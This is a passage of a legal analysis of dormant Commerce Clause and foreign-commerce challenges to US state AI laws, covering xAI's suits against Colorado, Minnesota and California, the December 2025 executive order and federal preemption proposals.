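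The usual argument for having courts deal with conflicting state laws is that Congress is too slow. The law professor Ernest Brown argued in 1957 that Congress had no regular process for reviewing state laws and little time to do so. This argument is strong for an obscure state law, such as a rule about mudguards, that few members of Congress will hear of. It is weaker for AI, since the Senate has already considered and rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Frazier and Thierer themselves want Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop guidelines like those in the New York and California laws.

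CSIS sees value in letting states go first. The strictest proposals have mostly failed, more modest ones have passed, and Congress can learn from both. This pattern is some evidence that states can avoid contradictory rules without court intervention. But the laws are similar partly because the same companies, experts and campaign groups advised legislators in several states, and the similarity may not last. A legislature that thinks the shared template is too weak can depart from it, as Illinois did when it required audits.

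The argument for leaving the matter to Congress is strongest when state laws merely differ or overlap. If two states' laws made it impossible to publish the same weights lawfully in both, a developer could suffer serious harm before Congress acted, and a court would have a much better reason to intervene.

### The stricter rule for foreign commerce

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese laboratories, so a state that wants to protect its residents from dangerous downloads will often need to regulate a foreign company. The Commerce Clause also gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, and courts limit state regulation of foreign commerce more strictly than state regulation of interstate commerce. Foreign companies can invoke this limit themselves.

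In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers that passed through its ports. Japan already taxed their full value. If two US states had taxed the containers, the Supreme Court could have limited each to its fair share, but it had no such power over Japan. It struck down the county's tax and held that, in addition to applying the usual tests, courts must ask whether a state tax creates a substantial risk of double taxation by different countries and whether it prevents the United States from speaking with "one voice" on foreign trade.

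The Court applied the same questions more leniently in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). California taxed multinational groups based on their worldwide income, despite strong objections from the British government and criticism from US officials. The Court upheld the tax. Congress had known about this method for years and had considered bills to stop it but passed none, and the executive branch's objections did not have the force of law.

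### A Chinese laboratory's weights

Suppose a Chinese laboratory posts its weights on a public repository, and a resident of Illinois downloads them. Illinois requires every developer that offers such weights to its residents to publish a safety framework, wherever the developer is based. Like the Texas developer, the laboratory can object that Illinois is regulating work done elsewhere. It can also use the two questions from *Japan Line*, but the Supreme Court designed them for taxes, so a judge would have to adapt them.

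For a Chinese developer, the nearest equivalent of double taxation is regulation by both China and Illinois. Two sets of safety paperwork are not much of a problem, since the developer can complete both. It would have a better case if Chinese law prohibited it from publishing something that Illinois required. The redaction clauses in the enacted laws cover conflicts with federal and state law but do not mention foreign law. A Chinese developer could therefore face conflicting requirements that an American one would not, unless it could justify the redaction on other grounds, such as protecting trade secrets. Still, a court might hesitate to let a foreign government's secrecy rules override a state's safety law.

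*Barclays* favours Illinois on the "one voice" question because the duty applies equally to Chinese and American companies and Congress has not prohibited it. The president's order of December 2025 opposes state AI laws, but under *Barclays* an executive policy is not enough by itself to invalidate them. Illinois's position would be weaker if the United States made a binding agreement with China on how to test models and Illinois's requirements were incompatible with it.

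A state would also take a greater risk if it singled out Chinese developers. Massachusetts once restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the law violated the foreign-commerce rule, among other limits. The Supreme Court affirmed the next year, but only because federal sanctions preempted the law. A state ban on downloading Chinese models would invite a similar challenge.

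It is harder to tell whether some bills target foreign developers. CSIS thinks Michigan's HB 4668 may be designed to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. The bill would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in computation if the developer had also spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS also links DeepSeek to an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which covered models "distilled" from larger ones, meaning trained on their outputs. New York later dropped that provision. Neither text singles out China, and an American company with a cheap but powerful model would have the same duties. A challenger would need evidence that legislators wanted to exclude a foreign competitor rather than reduce a danger.

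The enacted laws may not cover many Chinese models. Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above the computation threshold included no Chinese ones, and efficient training can produce a capable model below that threshold. When a law does apply, a laboratory with no money or staff in the United States can ignore a penalty more easily than the Texas developer can. A state might have more success imposing a duty on the American repositories and cloud companies that distribute Chinese weights, but those companies did not train the models and may know little about how the models were tested.

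## Court challenges to state AI laws since 2025

xAI raised the arguments about territory and burden in federal court in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over its AI Act. Colorado repealed the Act five weeks later, before a judge ruled on either argument. xAI has also sued California and Minnesota over AI laws, but in those cases it relied on other parts of the Constitution. None of its three suits challenges the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

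### The executive order and the Task Force

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump objected that state-by-state regulation of AI creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", that some states make developers embed ideological bias in their models, and that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders, impinging on interstate commerce". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the Colorado case, quotes the order at length.

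The order's complaint that some state laws regulate people outside the state is the Commerce Clause argument, although a patchwork of state laws could also be evidence of a burden on interstate commerce. The quoted passages do not identify which laws reach too far. Trump named only Colorado's law, and criticised it for distorting models' answers, not for regulating people outside Colorado. His view of the Constitution does not bind judges, and according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the order, modern geolocation has weakened the Commerce Clause argument.

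The order also called for an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Department set it up on 9 January 2026. According to an article for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, the Task Force is to sue over laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that existing federal regulations preempt, or that are otherwise unlawful.

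The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March and to make states that had them ineligible for certain broadband grants. By late June the department had published neither the list nor the funding notice. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for the list before considering a federal disclosure standard that might preempt state ones. Lawsuits were therefore the part of the plan furthest along, but Jung points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that the plaintiff has to prove the law unconstitutional.

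### What Colorado required

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI use that unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or similar characteristics. It covered systems that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical treatment. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. They also had to explain their precautions to business customers and the public, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had discriminated. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation.

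Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations about the Act when he signed it in May 2024. Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Legislators postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026 without changing its content.

The Colorado Act applied only if the developer did business in Colorado and the person affected was a Colorado resident. It did not require the resident to be in Colorado at the time of the decision, or the decision to be made there. xAI based its territorial claim on the absence of these requirements.

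### The claim about territory

xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, though it acknowledged having business customers and many registered users there. It asked the court to imagine a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that buys access to Grok, xAI's main model. A Coloradan visits one of the company's clinics in another state, and the clinic uses Grok in a decision about her treatment. xAI could then be liable under Colorado law, although it developed the model, sold it and saw it used entirely outside Colorado.

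The company argued that a state may not directly regulate conduct that "neither occurs nor is directed within its borders". It based this rule partly on the Commerce Clause and partly on the equality of the states, and it also cited due process cases. In the Illinois drug-price case, Kendall found no such rule in the Commerce Clause. A judge who agreed could still have considered the other grounds, so including them was sensible after *Ross*.

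Its closest precedent was *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota law that covered bullion dealers' transactions with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. But the Eighth Circuit decided that case before *Ross*, and its decisions do not bind courts in Colorado.

The clinic example exposes a weakness in the Act, because a patient's home address is a poor reason for Colorado to govern a decision made in another state. But it would have justified only a narrow order that stopped Colorado from applying the Act to decisions made elsewhere and let it keep applying the Act in Denver. xAI also relied on the footnote in *Ross* about people with "no connection to the State", but that description hardly fits xAI, which has many users in Colorado.

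The Texas developer fits that description better, but the Act would have covered the developer only if free downloads counted as doing business in Colorado. If a broader law did apply, xAI's proposed rule would not clearly protect the developer, because a court would have to decide whether someone who posts weights publicly has directed them at every state.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also urged the court to block the Act. It said Colorado was trying to regulate developers "with no in-state presence" whose systems affected a single resident. That is accurate for developers without an office in Colorado, but misleading for those that did no business there, because the Act did not cover them.

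### The claim about burden

Under *Pike*, xAI argued that it would have to change Grok nationwide to satisfy Colorado, and that retraining the model would take a large investment, though its *Pike* claim gave no figure. It called the Act's benefits speculative because legislators had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating, and because federal and state laws already prohibited discrimination in areas such as employment and housing. To show that the burden was excessive, it mostly quoted federal officials on the importance of American leadership in AI, and it also quoted Weiser's own criticism of the Act.

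An industry's importance does not show how much a single law burdens it. Elsewhere in its complaint, xAI explained that developers can steer a model with standing instructions (system prompts) and with filters that check its answers before users see them. Colorado could have replied that xAI could use these tools for customers in Colorado without retraining Grok. But doing so would not have solved the problem of the Coloradan at an out-of-state clinic, so both Commerce Clause claims were strongest for decisions made outside Colorado.

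xAI had one advantage in this court. The Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Colorado, had decided *Johnson*, the 1999 case about New Mexico's internet law. xAI quoted its statement that the internet requires a "cohesive national scheme of regulation" and argued that AI does too. The judge would have had to decide how much of that reasoning survives *Ross* and better geolocation.

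Both claims concern customers who use Grok as a service. They don't cover downloadable models, although xAI published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024.

### A federal intervention on other grounds

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case on xAI's side. Both of its counts were about equal protection, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Department argued that developers could avoid liability for unintended statistical differences only by treating people differently by race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

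The Department left out interstate commerce, although the Task Force's instructions mention it. The omission is only weak evidence that the Department doubted the Commerce Clause claims, because it intervened under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the attorney general join private lawsuits about equal protection. To support the Commerce Clause claims, it would have needed another route, such as a separate brief.

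Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might replace the Act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then ruled out penalties and investigations for alleged violations up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado had agreed to this, and the judge did not consider whether the Act was constitutional, so Jung overstates the result in counting it as the Task Force's first win.

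Colorado repealed its AI Act on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as still open in October, with enforcement suspended and Weiser preparing rules under the new law.

xAI's original Commerce Clause claims are probably moot, because courts rarely issue orders against a law that no longer exists. The company could amend its complaint to challenge the new law, SB 26-189. The clinic example would help xAI only if that law also applies to Colorado residents when they are in other states.

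### Minnesota and California

xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools for making fake nude images on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a litigation tracker's page on the case, lists only a First Amendment theory. The state's answer, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), does not discuss the Commerce Clause either.

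In September the trial judge refused to block the ban, partly because of xAI's delay, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives other challengers little to cite.

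Minnesota argued that Grok's image generator is a tool, not speech, and this argument could still affect developers of downloadable models. The state cited a 2026 Third Circuit decision about Defense Distributed, which publishes gun files, and summarised it as holding that code for 3D-printing guns was not expressive. If courts took the same view of model weights, developers would find free-speech claims harder to win and might rely more on the Commerce Clause.

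Minnesota's ban covers downloadable tools as well as websites. The state pointed out that xAI had admitted it could switch off the feature. A developer could not do that for an image model people had already downloaded, so it would have a stronger argument than xAI that it cannot keep its product out of Minnesota.

In *xAI v. Bonta*, filed in December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets, compel it to speak and be too vague about what it had to publish. A judge declined to block the law in March 2026. xAI did not make a Commerce Clause claim.

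California's AB 2013 would have been a good law on which to test a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. It applies when a developer makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they pay, and it has no computation threshold. The Texas developer would probably have to publish a summary of its training data when it posted its weights. The law applies in much the same circumstances as Law C, the hypothetical rule about offering weights to people in the state, and imposes a duty similar to Law E's publication requirement. California would have a fairly strong defence, since the law requires developers to document their training data but does not tell them how to train.

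### Why the frontier laws may wait longer

The companies with the most money to sue have less reason to challenge the frontier safety laws. Leading developers endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and would find it awkward to call the law unconstitutional. Some also want states to keep their powers. Jung quotes Anthropic's view that federal preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in favour of the states.

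The duties are also a small burden compared with a lawsuit and the publicity it would bring. xAI told the Colorado court that many frontier laboratories already publish reports on how they test for bias, citing its own model reports. It argued that Colorado would therefore gain little from compulsory disclosure. But a state could use the same fact in a *Pike* case to show that compulsory disclosure adds little to companies' costs.

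Companies that sue often have better odds with free-speech claims than with dormant Commerce Clause claims. If a law compels speech with a particular content, the state usually has to prove that it needs the law and has drafted it narrowly, whereas under *Pike* the challenger has to prove that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive. In its Colorado complaint, xAI cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) and *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025) to argue that the stricter free-speech test applies to compulsory statements about a company's services and their risks.

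States can cite *Zauderer* (1985) in response, which allows a more lenient test for factual and uncontroversial commercial information. xAI contended that this exception covers only misleading advertising, and that judgments about bias are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The same dispute would arise over SB 53, because a safety framework includes both facts about a company's procedures and judgments about catastrophic risk. A judge who blocked the framework requirement as compelled speech would not need to consider interstate commerce.

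The large developers based in California cannot argue that SB 53 reaches beyond the state's borders to regulate them. They could make that argument against the New York and Illinois laws, but they have paying customers in both states. A free-speech ruling against SB 53, however, would help them as much as it would help a company in Texas.

Companies that wait to sue also take a risk. SB 53 is already in force, and most of the New York and Illinois duties are about to begin. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office contrasted xAI's late suit with three challenges to a state ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Those plaintiffs filed within about a week of the governor's signature, one of them before it, and the court had time to rule before the ban took effect. The Eighth Circuit's order suggests that delay does not always rule out relief, but a company that sues after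 complying with a law for a year will find it harder to claim an emergency. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so companies have more time to challenge those.

The federal government can sue without waiting for a developer to do so. It was one of the plaintiffs in the prediction-market cases, and the Task Force could likewise sue over a frontier law. Jung expects the Department to have a harder time in cases it brings alone than it did in Colorado, where xAI had already sued.

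### Federal preemption after the 2026 elections

Congress could make many of these lawsuits unnecessary. In March 2026 the White House asked it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and members of both parties have proposed ways to do so. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

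The proposals would leave different amounts of work for the dormant Commerce Clause:

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | What would remain of the Commerce Clause dispute |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn | Preempt those that conflict with its own provisions | Disputes about all other state laws |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell | Support voluntary federal standards, with any preemption left to implication | Probably nearly all of it |
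| Great American AI Act, the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Preempt rules aimed at model development for three years, but keep general laws and rules on distribution and use | Disputes about rules on distributing weights |
| FRONTIER Act, also by Obernolte and Trahan | Preempt new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Disputes about other duties, such as a bar on release |
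| "Floor preemption", which Trahan supported in November | Keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one | Disputes about the stricter laws |

Jung thinks the Young and Cantwell bill would let federal agencies take over the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws by implication. That seems optimistic, because a state can usually require something that a federal guideline only recommends. A developer that wanted to avoid a state testing duty would need Congress to displace it more clearly.

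The Great American AI Act would have left it unclear whether states could regulate downloadable weights. It would have preempted state laws "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" but preserved those on "distribution" and "offering". Law C sets a condition for offering weights, so a state could argue that the Act preserved it. A developer would answer that the required tests are part of development. If the state won, the developer could still bring a Commerce Clause claim, since Congress would have left the law in place without authorising it. If the developer won, the state could enforce the law again after three years, and the Commerce Clause dispute would resume.

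Law D would be in less danger under that draft, at least if the liability came from ordinary negligence law, because the draft preserved laws "of general applicability". A liability statute written specifically for AI developers would be easier to challenge.

Broad preemption looks less likely in the new Congress. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had already said that the June draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. A federal minimum standard that let stricter state laws continue might attract more Democratic votes, but Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and could veto it. If neither side can pass its version, the courts will still have to apply the dormant Commerce Clause to these laws.

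Congress could also settle the question in the states' favour by declaring that a state may apply its safety rules to any developer whose weights are available to the state's residents. Under *Prudential*, that would remove the dormant Commerce Clause objection even to Law A as applied to public releases. The Texas developer could still argue that due process requires a closer connection to the state than a stranger's download.
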